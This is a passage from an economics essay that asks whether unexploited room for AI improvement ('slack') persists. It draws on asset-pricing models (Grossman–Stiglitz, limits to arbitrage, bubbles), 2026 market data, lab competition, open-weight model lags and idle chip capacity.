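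In 2026, bond investors were still accepting interest rates far below those that Chow and colleagues associate with early AI. Data-centre developers paid at most 7.2% before inflation on their investment-grade bonds, and safe government debt pays less. Investors who gave transformative AI a 50% chance within five years should have demanded about 16% after inflation. Christiano now puts the chance of superintelligence within a single year at about a third, so on this theory most bond investors must strongly disagree with him.

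Low rates may have another explanation. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, people have a reason to save if growth will bring medical treatments that nobody can buy today. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Rates on bonds of every maturity fall slightly, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

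Chow and colleagues thought unequal gains from AI would only weaken the rise in interest rates, because the wealthy people who expect to gain most also have the most influence on prices. Maresca shows that rates can instead fall. A worker who fears losing her wages to AI has good reason to save in safe assets, and if enough people do this, they push rates down. His figures depend on his assumptions, but they make it hard to read low rates as a clear sign that investors expect slow AI progress.

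Share prices are no easier to interpret. Rapid growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board adds that people may buy AI shares as insurance. Chen wrote the preface, where he explains that AI agents generated the rest of the paper from his outline. He chose the best of five drafts and corrected some errors by hand. He also warns that one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written because he forgot to tell the agents to leave out extinction risk. The results on share prices do not rely on that proposition.

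In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. AI stocks therefore pay most when the household most needs money, so the household will pay extra for them. If such an advance has a 1% chance each year and no chance of causing extinction, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks 13.3 times. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8.

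The premium arises because the household cannot buy most of the AI capital it needs protection against. Founders and early investors own much of it, and some of the companies that will matter do not exist yet. If ordinary investors could buy all of it, they could insure themselves fully and most of the premium would disappear. High prices for AI shares therefore do not prove that investors expect AI to benefit them, or that they have made a mistake. But high share prices do make it cheaper for listed AI companies to raise money, which works against the discount that noise traders cause.

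Chen's only comparison with real prices is loose. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could explain part of the gap, and both indexes contain many AI companies. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 let the public buy into a leading lab, but it offered only about 5% of the company's shares, and nobody can yet buy shares in the labs that might overtake it.

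## Costly information and the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs know what an asset is worth, as do the rational traders who worry about shifts in other investors' sentiment. In practice, someone has to find this out by reading accounts, visiting factories or testing a product, and that work costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this cost can keep prices away from fundamental value even when no one is short of capital or has to sell early.

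Share prices have to stay wrong by enough to make research worth paying for, which Grossman and Stiglitz called "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". If prices already reflected everything that anyone could learn about companies, an analyst who paid for research could do no better than somebody who just looked at the prices, so everyone would stop paying for it. But if nobody did research, prices couldn't reflect it, and the first trader to pay for some could easily profit, so research would start again.

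### How many traders pay

Their model has a safe asset and a risky one that pays

u = θ + ε.

All traders have the same risk aversion, a. Any of them can learn θ by paying c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Those who pay buy more of the asset when θ is high, which pushes up its price. The others understand this and try to infer θ from the price. They can't do so exactly, because the asset's supply also varies at random and a high price may only reflect a small supply. This noise doesn't require anybody to be mistaken, unlike the noise in De Long and colleagues' model.

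Paying for information becomes less worthwhile as more people do it. The price follows θ more closely, so the uninformed learn more for free. The informed also make their money by trading with the uninformed, and now more of them share fewer trading partners. Traders keep switching until both groups are equally well off, which happens when

Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac).

The left side is the ratio of the residual variance faced by someone who sees only the price to that faced by someone who knows θ. If risk aversion times cost, ac, is 0.1, the ratio is e^0.2, or about 1.22. The uninformed then face about 22% more residual variance than the informed, and saving the fee exactly compensates them for it.

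The gap grows with the cost of information and with risk aversion, because cautious traders take smaller positions and reveal less through the price. If θ and ε vary equally, the model gives these results:

| Risk aversion × cost | Extra variance for the uninformed | Share of the variation in θ that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 51% |
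| 0.3 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.35 or more | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, information costs more than it is worth even to the only person who has it, so nobody buys any.

More noise leaves the gap unchanged. Noise hides what informed traders are doing, which makes research more profitable, so more traders do it, and the extra research exactly cancels the extra noise. In the case with a 22% gap, if a and both variances equal 1, about 19% of traders pay for information when the asset's supply has a standard deviation of 0.1. Doubling that standard deviation raises the share to about 38%.

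Grossman and Stiglitz found that a market with affordable information and no noise has no equilibrium, because the price reveals whatever informed traders know. They also found that trading falls toward zero as noise disappears. They could prove these results only for one kind of risk aversion and for normally distributed payoffs, so the exact cancellation may not hold elsewhere. They did not think they had refuted Fama, because prices in their model reveal nearly all information when it is cheap.

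### From prices to experiments

AI labs also have to pay to find out what works. Suppose twenty published papers each describe a training trick that improves the legal reasoning of small models. Only one trick in four also works on a large model, and testing each one costs $2 million, so finding a working trick costs $8 million on average. Labs will run the tests if a working trick is worth $12 million, but if it is worth only $6 million, sensible labs won't, and about five published tricks that would improve large models will go unused.

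Some visible slack should therefore always remain, with each piece worth no more than it costs to find. A field could eliminate all its slack only by running many tests that lose money.

If this reasoning is right, there should be many small gaps and no large one. The five improvements in the example are worth less than $40 million together, because labs would already have looked for anything more valuable. As AI companies gain customers, each trick becomes worth more, and labs adopt the tricks one at a time as their values pass $8 million. A burst of adoption is possible if experiments suddenly become cheaper. If a test cost $200,000, finding a working trick would cost $800,000, and labs could work through most of the backlog at once. A backlog of twenty papers would hardly matter, but several thousand might produce a noticeable rise.

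A large gap could persist if closing it requires a single decisive experiment that nobody can split into cheaper parts. If the experiment costs $2 billion and has a 10% chance of success, the prize must exceed $20 billion for the experiment to be worth running.

Labs can also misjudge how likely a test is to succeed. If a test costs $50 million and they think it has a 1% chance of success, they will run it only if success would be worth more than $5 billion. If the true chance is 50%, an improvement worth $4 billion goes unused although finding it would cost $100 million on average. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders cannot make this mistake, because they know how useful the information will be on average before they buy it. A single public success, such as OpenAI's costly experiment with the language model GPT-3 in 2020, can correct the mistake for everybody at once, and the slack it caused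 may then disappear quickly.

Christiano would probably answer that someone can usually run a smaller version first. A lab might train a model a hundredth of the size, at a tiny fraction of the cost, to see whether the trick helps, much as a trader can learn part of θ from the price. The results of large experiments would then rarely surprise anyone. But this works only if small models give some sign of the improvement, and Yudkowsky's thresholds rule that out.

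The shortage of chips is a further reason to expect more slack than the model implies. In the model, anyone can pay c and become informed, so research continues until it earns no extra reward. In practice, few organisations have the chips to test ideas on the largest models. If a lab can run ten such tests a month and has thirty promising ideas, it will run the best ten and postpone others that would also have paid for themselves. The remaining slack then depends on how many chips the lab has as well as on the price of a test.

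### When rivals copy the answer

A trader who learns θ buys before the price has fully adjusted. If other people learn θ the next day, she keeps her profit, and their buying may even help her. A lab, by contrast, usually has to sell an improved model for months to recover what it spent, and rivals can study the model during that time. They may read a paper on the method, hire someone who worked on it, or reproduce it by trial and error now that they know it can be done. They can also train their own model on the better model's outputs (distillation).

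Suppose a trick costs a lab $8 million to find and earns it an extra $2 million a month until rivals have it too. The lab needs a four-month lead to recover its spending. If rivals catch up in two months, only tricks that earn at least $4 million a month are worth looking for. When rivals copy twice as fast, labs therefore leave alone improvements up to twice as large.

If copying were instant, labs could stop searching for improvements altogether. In the trading model, traders always resume research because it is most profitable when nobody else is doing it. But a lab whose discovery leaks on the day of release gains little from it, even if no other lab is searching. It might still search for improvements it could use privately, for example in its own research.

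Labs have some protection from copying that works like noise. A new model usually contains many changes, so rivals can measure that it is better without knowing which change mattered. This helps a lab keep its own inventions secret, but it helps much less with visible slack, because the method is already public and rivals only need to learn that it works on a large model. Copying therefore discourages the use of visible slack more than it discourages secret research, and each lab has some reason to let another pay for the first test.

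Copying also spreads improvements faster. Ten labs that each search in secret for the same trick spend $80 million in total. If nine can copy the tenth, they don't have to repeat its failures and can spend the money they save on testing other ideas. A small lab's discovery may also be worth far more to a rival with ten times as many chips, in which case copying improves the best model as well as helping the followers.

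On balance, copying does the most damage when a test is expensive and the lab running it can recover the money only by staying ahead. It is most useful when the test is cheap or someone would have run it anyway. University researchers, for instance, publish results to advance their careers and don't need a lead over anyone.

Short leads can even push labs to search harder. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep its advantage unless it improved its model or offered better services around it. A lab in this position searches partly to keep its existing customers. That pressure disappears if its rivals also stop searching, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for the first test.

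### Seven weeks at the top

Leads at the frontier of AI have become much shorter. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of general capability for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The improvements from one leader to the next also became smaller. A field full of small gaps would produce roughly this pattern, although labs may simply have started releasing each improvement sooner. These figures are for individual models, so they may include cases where a lab overtook its own model.

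Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a stricter test of how long a capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025, so copying does not seem to be getting steadily faster. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. The lag also varies by skill, according to results on hacking in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and on a test using photos of half-built IKEA furniture in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

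| Model that is behind | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | General | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, same day (Raschka) | General | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, average for 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model, October 2026 (Barry) | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
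| Chinese models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | General | 7 months |

These numbers depend heavily on the tests. By Raschka's count, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed models of mid-May 2024 when it came out that July, a lag of only 71 days. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, combined four other tests and found that open models did not match GPT-4o, also released that May, until December. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single number, because a single number hides which abilities open models have and lack.

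None of these lags directly measures copying, because two labs can reach the same result independently. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models could attack simulated company networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and was the second model to complete one long attack from start to finish. Both models appeared in April, which left almost no time for imitation. The institute's explanation was that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, which every frontier lab was already working on.

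Anthropic soon moved ahead again. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed that attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. The newer version also completed a second attack, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts.

If matching were mostly copying, making copying harder should lengthen the lags. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that Chinese models could drop up to nine months behind after a crackdown on distillation. But export controls and immature Chinese chips are also holding the same labs back, so a longer lag would not reveal how much of their earlier speed came from distillation.

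The value of a lead also depends on how easily customers can switch suppliers. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programming tool Codex quickly closed the gap with Anthropic's Claude Code, and that companies were avoiding long commitments so they could switch. A lab with a better model can therefore win customers within weeks and lose them just as quickly.

A three-month lead can still pay very well. If an improvement accounted for 5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion, one quarter's lead would bring in about $850 million before costs, roughly a hundred times the price of finding a working trick in the earlier example. At this scale, the risk of being copied should rarely stop a large lab from testing a cheap and promising idea from a public paper. That risk matters more for experiments that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and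 for small labs that need longer to turn a better model into sales. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so they may have benefited for longer than the release dates suggest.

### Ideas too good to share

Shleifer and Vishny's investors can't judge a trading strategy, but some banks can, so a trader with a good idea and little money could go to one of those banks for funding. Kondo and Papanikolaou argue in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage* that a bank that understands the idea can also use it without her. The economist Kenneth Arrow had described the general problem, which is that buyers won't pay a fair price for an idea until they have heard it, and by then they don't need to pay.

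In one model, a trader discovers that two assets with different prices will pay the same amount. She can take only a small position with her own money. She could tell a bank about the opportunity and ask for more money, but no court could enforce the bank's promise to help because a judge couldn't tell what she had revealed. If they meet only once, the bank would always take the idea, so she says nothing.

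A bank that expects to meet many traders has a reputation to protect, because later traders will avoid a bank that steals ideas. The value of that reputation depends on how good future traders' ideas will be on average, while the temptation to steal depends on how good the current idea is. The bank will therefore steal an idea only when it is unusually good.

Suppose the trader can hold one unit of the trade, the bank's reputation is worth 3, and each unit traded moves each asset's price by 1. For a price gap of 8 and a gap of 10, the model gives:

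| | Gap of 8 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's profit if she keeps quiet | 6 | 8 |
| Trader's profit if the bank steals the idea | 3 | 4 |
| Most the bank can earn honestly | 2 | 4.5 |
| Bank's profit from stealing | 4.5 | 8 |
| Extra profit from stealing | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| What happens | She tells the bank | She keeps quiet |
| Gap after trading | 4 | 8 |

Honesty is worth more than theft up to a gap of 9. Above that, she trades alone with too little money, and the better opportunity ends up with twice the remaining gap.

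Some of the usual remedies make banks more tempted to steal a trader's idea. Competition between banks cuts the profit from honest dealing, so each bank has less to lose by stealing. A richer trader can do more on her own, so she gains less from the bank and the bank earns less from helping her. A trader with no money has no reason to stay silent, since she would earn nothing without the bank. Employment contracts help only partly, because the bank has to cap pay so that impostors with no real idea don't apply to gamble with its money, and the cap also puts off the people with the best ideas.

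An AI researcher who needs chips can face the same choice. Suppose she has tested a new training method on a few dozen chips and wants ten thousand. A frontier lab can judge her results quickly, but its staff could also repeat them within a week. She might share a modest improvement in return for a job or a research grant. If she thinks the method is worth billions, she may prefer to start a company, raise what she can without revealing details, and train a much smaller model than the method warrants. If the theoretical model holds here, a researcher who can already raise a few million dollars will also be more secretive than one who can raise nothing.

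Kondo and Papanikolaou think the best backers are people who understand an idea but can't carry it out, such as hedge fund investors with no trading desk of their own. In AI, that would be a venture firm with good technical advisers and no lab. The chipmakers and cloud companies that invest in labs are also well informed, but sharing an idea with a cloud company that trains its own models is riskier because it could use the idea itself. Competition may help an AI researcher more than it helps the trader in Kondo and Papanikolaou's model. They cite work by James Anton and Dennis Yao in which an inventor gets paid because she can threaten to reveal the idea to the buyer's rival. That threat could be credible in AI because several frontier labs would strongly want to keep a valuable method from one another.

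Theft matters much less for visible slack, because the researcher has no secret to protect. But fear of theft can hold back a private idea for years, until its owner finds a backer she trusts. Other labs would then see a sudden improvement that nothing public had led them to expect.

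## Bubbles and the view that AI receives too much investment

Scarce capital, nervous investors and costly experiments can all lead labs to build too little. By late 2026, many professional investors thought AI companies were investing too much. If they are right, little visible slack should remain, because companies that fund even bad projects will usually have funded the good ones first.

### How overspending uses up slack

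Suppose a lab funds every project it expects to return at least $1.10 for each dollar spent. In a boom, investors give it so much money that it also funds projects returning only 70 cents. Its shareholders lose money on the extra projects, but some of those projects still improve its models.

The legal-test company's $10 million improvement, which would earn back only $8 million, is a project of this kind. Investors who wrongly expect it to earn $12 million will pay for it. They lose $2 million, and the slack disappears. A bubble can therefore eliminate slack that would remain in an efficient market.

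The view that AI receives too much investment does not assume that investors are wise, so much of Yudkowsky's criticism of Christiano does not apply to it. If investors will fund almost anything called AI, they will fund the good opportunities without having to recognise them. Models would then already be close to the best that anyone could build, leaving little room for a sudden jump in capability. The greater danger would be a slowdown, because labs would drop loss-making projects once the funding stopped.

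### Fund managers change their minds

In its monthly survey for November 2025, Bank of America asked 202 professional fund managers, who together managed $550 billion, whether companies were investing too much or too little. Those who said too much outnumbered those who said too little by 20 percentage points. Lichtenberg (2025), in *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears*, reports that managers had not, on balance, expressed this view since August 2005, and that the bank linked the change to the size and financing of AI spending. In the survey, 53% also said AI shares were in a bubble, and 53% said AI was already making companies more productive. Both can be true, since a useful technology can still attract too much investment.

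Many managers kept buying anyway. In early October 2026, those holding more technology shares than their benchmark outnumbered those holding fewer by 37 percentage points, the widest margin since August 2020, according to 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报”* (2026). About 45% of the managers surveyed expected an AI bubble in 2027, and 42% did not.

A month later the margin had shrunk to 12 points, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006. A record net 38% of managers said companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, according to البيان's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026). *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16% wanted companies to invest more, and that managers most often named hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis.

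These answers concern returns to shareholders, and fund managers have no special knowledge of what labs could still build. Their opinions may also follow prices, since an index of chip shares had already fallen 27% from its early-October level. Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the share of managers naming an AI bubble as the biggest risk rose from 23% to 34% in a month, but it had been 45% a year earlier. Some large banks were still optimistic, and Goldman Sachs analysts expected the S&P 500 to rise 17% over the next year.

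Michael Burry, the investor who profited from the collapse of American mortgage bonds in 2007–08, went further than selling. *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that he doubled his holding of put options on the Nasdaq 100 share index and compared the index's October high to March 2000, when the dot-com bubble peaked. A put option pays out if the price falls far enough before a fixed date. Buying one is safer than selling short because the buyer can lose only what the option cost, but the buyer earns nothing from a crash that comes after that date.

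*Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Burry also objects to how Nvidia's biggest customers account for the chips they buy. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. If a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over six years, it reports a $10 billion expense each year. If the chips are worth using for only three years, the true expense is $20 billion a year, and the company overstates its annual profit by $10 billion.

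On 25 November 2026 the Nasdaq 100 fell during trading to 20% below its October record. 凤凰网's *纳指100较纪录高点跌20%逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元市值蒸发，芯片股领跌* (2026) reports that the fall erased more than $8.5 trillion in market value and that Anthropic's shares had dropped below their $83 offer price the day before. The index was then 0.6% below its level at the start of the year, which implies that in early October it had been about 24% above that level. An investor who sold at the end of 2025 because of the bubble warnings missed that gain, but by late November the index was slightly below where it had been when they sold.

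Some of this decline reflected concerns other than AI spending. Nvidia's chief executive had left and returned soon after, and several opponents of new data centres had won seats in the American midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, lost another 2.36% on 4 December after a report that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) also cites a report that day that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter. That report bears more directly on overinvestment, although a company can miss an ambitious target and still grow quickly.

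### Whether the revenue is enough

Defenders of the spending can point to sales growth. When Anthropic went public, its valuation was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, but another four quarters of 47% quarterly growth would bring that same valuation below five times revenue. Dot-com valuations required more extreme assumptions. By one estimate, the internet sector's peak valuation implied that its average company would outgrow some of the fastest-growing companies in history and that investors would accept no return for decades.

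Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence because they are the spending that critics call excessive. Some of the cloud companies' revenue also comes from circular financing. Payments from customers who use AI in their own work are better evidence of whether the boom can last.

A rough calculation shows how much the hyperscalers need to earn. If they invest I and want a return of r a year from equipment that lasts n years, then

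yearly earnings needed = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

The four largest hyperscalers plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. To earn a 10% return, they need that investment to bring in $168 billion a year before depreciation if the equipment lasts six years, or $294 billion if it lasts three. By Matt Brill's count, the hyperscalers' yearly earnings have grown by $323 billion since the end of 2024. That growth exceeds either figure, but it also has to cover the companies' 2025 purchases, and part of it comes from advertising and shopping. The spending therefore looks sustainable if chips stay useful for six years, but harder to sustain if their useful life is as short as Burry claims.

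If the defenders are right, investors have not been paying for bad projects, and the argument that excess investment has used up the slack fails. The other limits to arbitrage could still hold AI back.

### Why traders stay in a bubble

In October 2026 many fund managers expected a bubble and held unusually large amounts of technology shares. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains how doing both can be rational. The traders in its model do not mind risk, can wait as long as they like, and together have enough money to correct the price, so neither a shortage of capital nor noise-trader risk holds them back.

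In the model, a share's price grows at a rate g, higher than the safe interest rate r. Good news justifies this growth at first. Then, at a moment nobody can observe, fundamental value starts growing only at r, while over-enthusiastic investors keep pushing the price up at g. The rational traders notice the gap between price and value one after another, and a trader who has just noticed it cannot tell whether she is among the first or the last.

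No single trader can burst the bubble, because the enthusiasts will buy whatever she sells. The price collapses once a certain fraction of the rational traders have sold. If that never happens, the bubble still bursts when it reaches its maximum size.

Each trader would like to sell just before the crash. For every extra moment she stays, she earns g − r more than she would from a safe investment. She also risks losing β, the fraction of the price that will vanish in the crash. If h is the hazard rate, the chance of a crash per unit of time given that none has happened yet, she should stay as long as

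h < (g − r)/β.

Suppose the price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than safe interest and a crash would wipe out 40% of it. The limit on the hazard rate is then 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 a year. A constant hazard rate of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of a crash within a year. If a trader knows the shares are overpriced but thinks the chance of a crash within a year is one in three, he should therefore keep them.

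Her patience has to shrink as the bubble grows, because she has more to lose. If fundamental value grows at the safe rate once the bubble begins, and the extra growth stays at 20 points, the limits are:

| Years since the bubble began | Loss in a crash | Highest hazard worth accepting, per year | Same hazard as a one-year chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.10 | 67% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.61 | 45% |
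| 4 | 55% | 0.36 | 30% |
| 6 | 70% | 0.29 | 25% |

In the model, rational traders never burst the bubble if they disagree enough about when it began. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that value stops keeping up with the price, and that news of the gap takes five years to reach every trader. Suppose also that half of them must sell to cause a crash, and that the bubble otherwise bursts by itself when it makes up 40% of the price, a little over two and a half years after it began. Each trader then waits about four months after discovering the bubble before selling. When it bursts, 51% of them know about it but only 45% have sold, too few to have brought the crash forward.

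If the news spreads faster, or fewer sellers are enough to cause a crash, the traders do bring it forward, though the bubble still grows for a while first. The bubble disappears from the model only when everybody learns of the gap at the same time. A public event can therefore matter more than the information in it, because it gives traders a common moment to sell. A first drop in the price can do the same.

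The turn in the autumn of 2026 looks rather like this. Managers had reported worries for a year, but prices moved suddenly after third-quarter results that everybody read in the same few weeks. Prices would also have fallen if investors had learned from those results that AI was less profitable than they thought, so the episode does not confirm the model. The model also simplifies a great deal. For most of the paper, it assumes that sales by rational traders do not affect the price until the crash, so nobody can see that others have started selling.

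### Hedge funds in 1999

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, studied what sophisticated investors did during the dot-com bubble. They collected the quarterly shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to report to the US financial regulator between 1998 and 2000, and focused on the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in about two years, peaked in March 2000 and lost more than half of their gains by the end of that year.

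These shares made up a larger part of the hedge funds' stock portfolios than of the market as a whole. The funds' extra exposure peaked in September 1999, six months before the crash. The reports do not cover short positions, but the funds' returns moved as if nothing had offset these holdings, so the funds were not also betting against the shares.

The funds also seem to have timed their trades skillfully. They tended to sell each technology share before it collapsed and move into others that were still rising. A portfolio copying their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter, but the funds had no such success in other industries. Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work closer to a clinical study than a formal test, because the sample is small. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) supports this account with broader evidence. Institutions bought more of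 the new technology shares than individuals did until March 2000, then sold heavily while individuals bought faster.

Two famous fund managers show how hard it was to time the technology bubble. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy technology shares that he thought were overpriced. His returns lagged the market, and his fund closed before the bubble burst. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, also thought the shares were overpriced but held them, and he resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. He said he had thought the bubble would last a little longer than it did.

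An AI executive who thinks the industry is overspending faces a choice like theirs. If she cuts her chip order and the boom lasts two more years, she loses customers to rivals that kept building. If she keeps buying and the boom ends, she has expensive equipment and too few customers. Rational executives can therefore add to an excess they can all see. If one hyperscaler publicly cut its spending, several others might do the same.

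### A builder can move alone

The same model gives a lab no reason to leave an improvement unbuilt. A lab can profit from a better AI model without waiting for others to agree, and it keeps its lead for longer if its rivals are slow. Uncertainty about when others will move leads a lab to hurry rather than wait as a trader would.

There are exceptions. In *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002), arbitrageurs delay correcting a mispricing because holding the position costs money and they do not know when their peers will join in. Some improvements in AI also depend on others acting. A new kind of chip is of little use until programmers write software for it, and programmers have little reason to do so until many people own the chip. Chipmakers and programmers may then wait for each other, although a company as large as Google can make its own chips and write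 the software too.

Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage*, looked for a similar difference between shares that seem overpriced and shares that seem underpriced. They reasoned that if risk stops arbitrageurs from correcting prices, mispricing should be worst among shares with large price swings that nobody can hedge. So they sorted shares by the size of those swings and compared returns.

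The pattern appeared for overpriced shares. Growth companies, recent losers and companies that had announced disappointing profits did especially badly afterwards when their shares were risky to bet against. It did not appear for apparently underpriced shares, such as those of value companies, recent winners and companies with surprisingly good profits. Their higher returns may be a reward for risk or have some other cause, but limits to arbitrage do not seem to explain why those returns persist.

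Slack resembles underpricing, so this evidence suggests that slack should be less likely to last than a bubble in AI shares. But Brav and colleagues measured only one limit, risk that cannot be hedged. Underpricing can still last when the few informed buyers run out of money, as it did for convertible bonds in 2005. There are also far fewer builders than buyers of shares. The asymmetry is therefore good evidence that financial overpricing cannot explain slack, but only moderate evidence that slack will be rare.

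### Too much money for one method

A field can also spend too much in total and still neglect a cheap improvement. In the legal test example, ten times the computing power adds ten questions to the score. Training with the usual method costs $10 million for a score of 60, $100 million for 70 and $1 billion for 80. Suppose a published but unfashionable method would add ten questions at any scale for an extra $20 million. A lab that ignores this method and spends another $900 million to go from 70 to 80 has both overspent and left slack.

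Booms encourage this kind of mistake if investors reward whatever worked last time. Managers can defend a large data centre by pointing to the last one, but they have no such record for an untested method. A company that has bought hundreds of thousands of chips suited to one kind of model will also prefer ideas that use them. Investment was similarly concentrated in a narrow part of the market in the dot-com years. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that, even among Nasdaq companies, the extreme rise and fall was largely confined to the shares with the highest prices relative to sales.

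However, booms also fund unusual ideas. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without a product to sell. A researcher with an unusual method is more likely to find backers during a boom than after a crash. The largest labs can also afford to test many cheap methods. A method that stays untried through a boom probably either looks worthless to almost everyone who could fund it or needs something that money cannot buy quickly.

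The claim that overinvestment has removed slack is strongest for improvements that need only more spending on familiar methods. If labs have bought too much computing power, then by definition they have already paid for the gains from scale that were worth the money. The claim is much weaker for neglected methods. A boom could even make the jump from such a method larger, because the lab that finally tries it will have far more chips to run it on.

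### Idle capacity after a crash

Overinvestment might also create slack later, if a crash leaves computing power unused. Similarly, much fibre-optic cable sat unused after 2001 because telephone and internet companies had laid far more than their customers needed.

They had relied on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. New equipment was also letting each strand of fibre carry many more signals, so capacity rose even where companies laid no new cable. By common estimates, companies were using less than 5% of America's long-distance fibre after the crash. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. That summer two Asian companies agreed to buy 61.5% of it for $250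 million.

This was an overhang of cable capacity, but internet use did not rise sharply when the price of capacity collapsed. Most homes still had slow connections, and services that needed fast ones had yet to be invented. YouTube appeared in 2005, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. The cheap fibre helped both, and users took up the spare capacity over many years.

A lab could put spare chips to work within weeks, because it can train a model on them without waiting for households to buy anything. That makes a sudden use of the overhang more likely than it was with fibre. But fibre in the ground lasts for decades, while a chip left idle for three years may cost more to run than a new one that does the same work.

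Chips are also less likely than fibre to sit idle. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour in electricity and upkeep. After a crash, its owner will keep renting it out as long as the price stays above 40 cents, even if the company that bought it has gone bankrupt. Fibre owners had to buy expensive equipment before they could light an unused strand, so leaving it dark was often cheaper. A glut of chips would therefore mostly lead to very low rents, and labs and universities would take advantage as rents fell.

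Chips might still go unused if creditors fought over them or the owner could not pay for electricity. Even then, the jump in capability when someone finally used them could be modest. Suppose the largest surviving lab trains on 50,000 chips, and a newcomer buys 200,000 that have been idle for two years. On the legal test, a model trained with four times the computing power answers about six more questions correctly. If better training methods double the effective computing power of each chip every year, they add about three correct answers a year, so the newcomer's model would be roughly two years ahead of that trend.

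The better methods developed during the two idle years would not add to the newcomer's lead, because the surviving lab has already been using them. They would give a lab a lead only if every lab had stopped training large models. The first to restart could then combine two years of better methods with the cheap chips and gain about twelve questions at once. Labs with paying customers are unlikely to stop for that long, because they could rent chips more cheaply than ever.

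The buildings and their power supply would outlast the chips. New data centres can wait years for a grid connection, which an abandoned data centre may already have. If funding returned after several years, companies could fill these sites with new chips much faster than they could build new ones, provided chipmakers had not closed factories in the meantime.

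## When leaving slack unused is the profitable choice

A lab that understands an improvement and can afford to build it may still wait, because the same improvement will cost less next year. Waiting is then neither a mistake nor a market failure, so slack alone does not prove that something is holding labs back.

### The option to wait

The usual rule is to invest in any project whose expected income, discounted to today, exceeds its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that this rule fails when a company cannot get its money back but could invest later, because investing now gives up a valuable chance to learn more first. Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The new option view of investment*, give a simple introduction to the idea.

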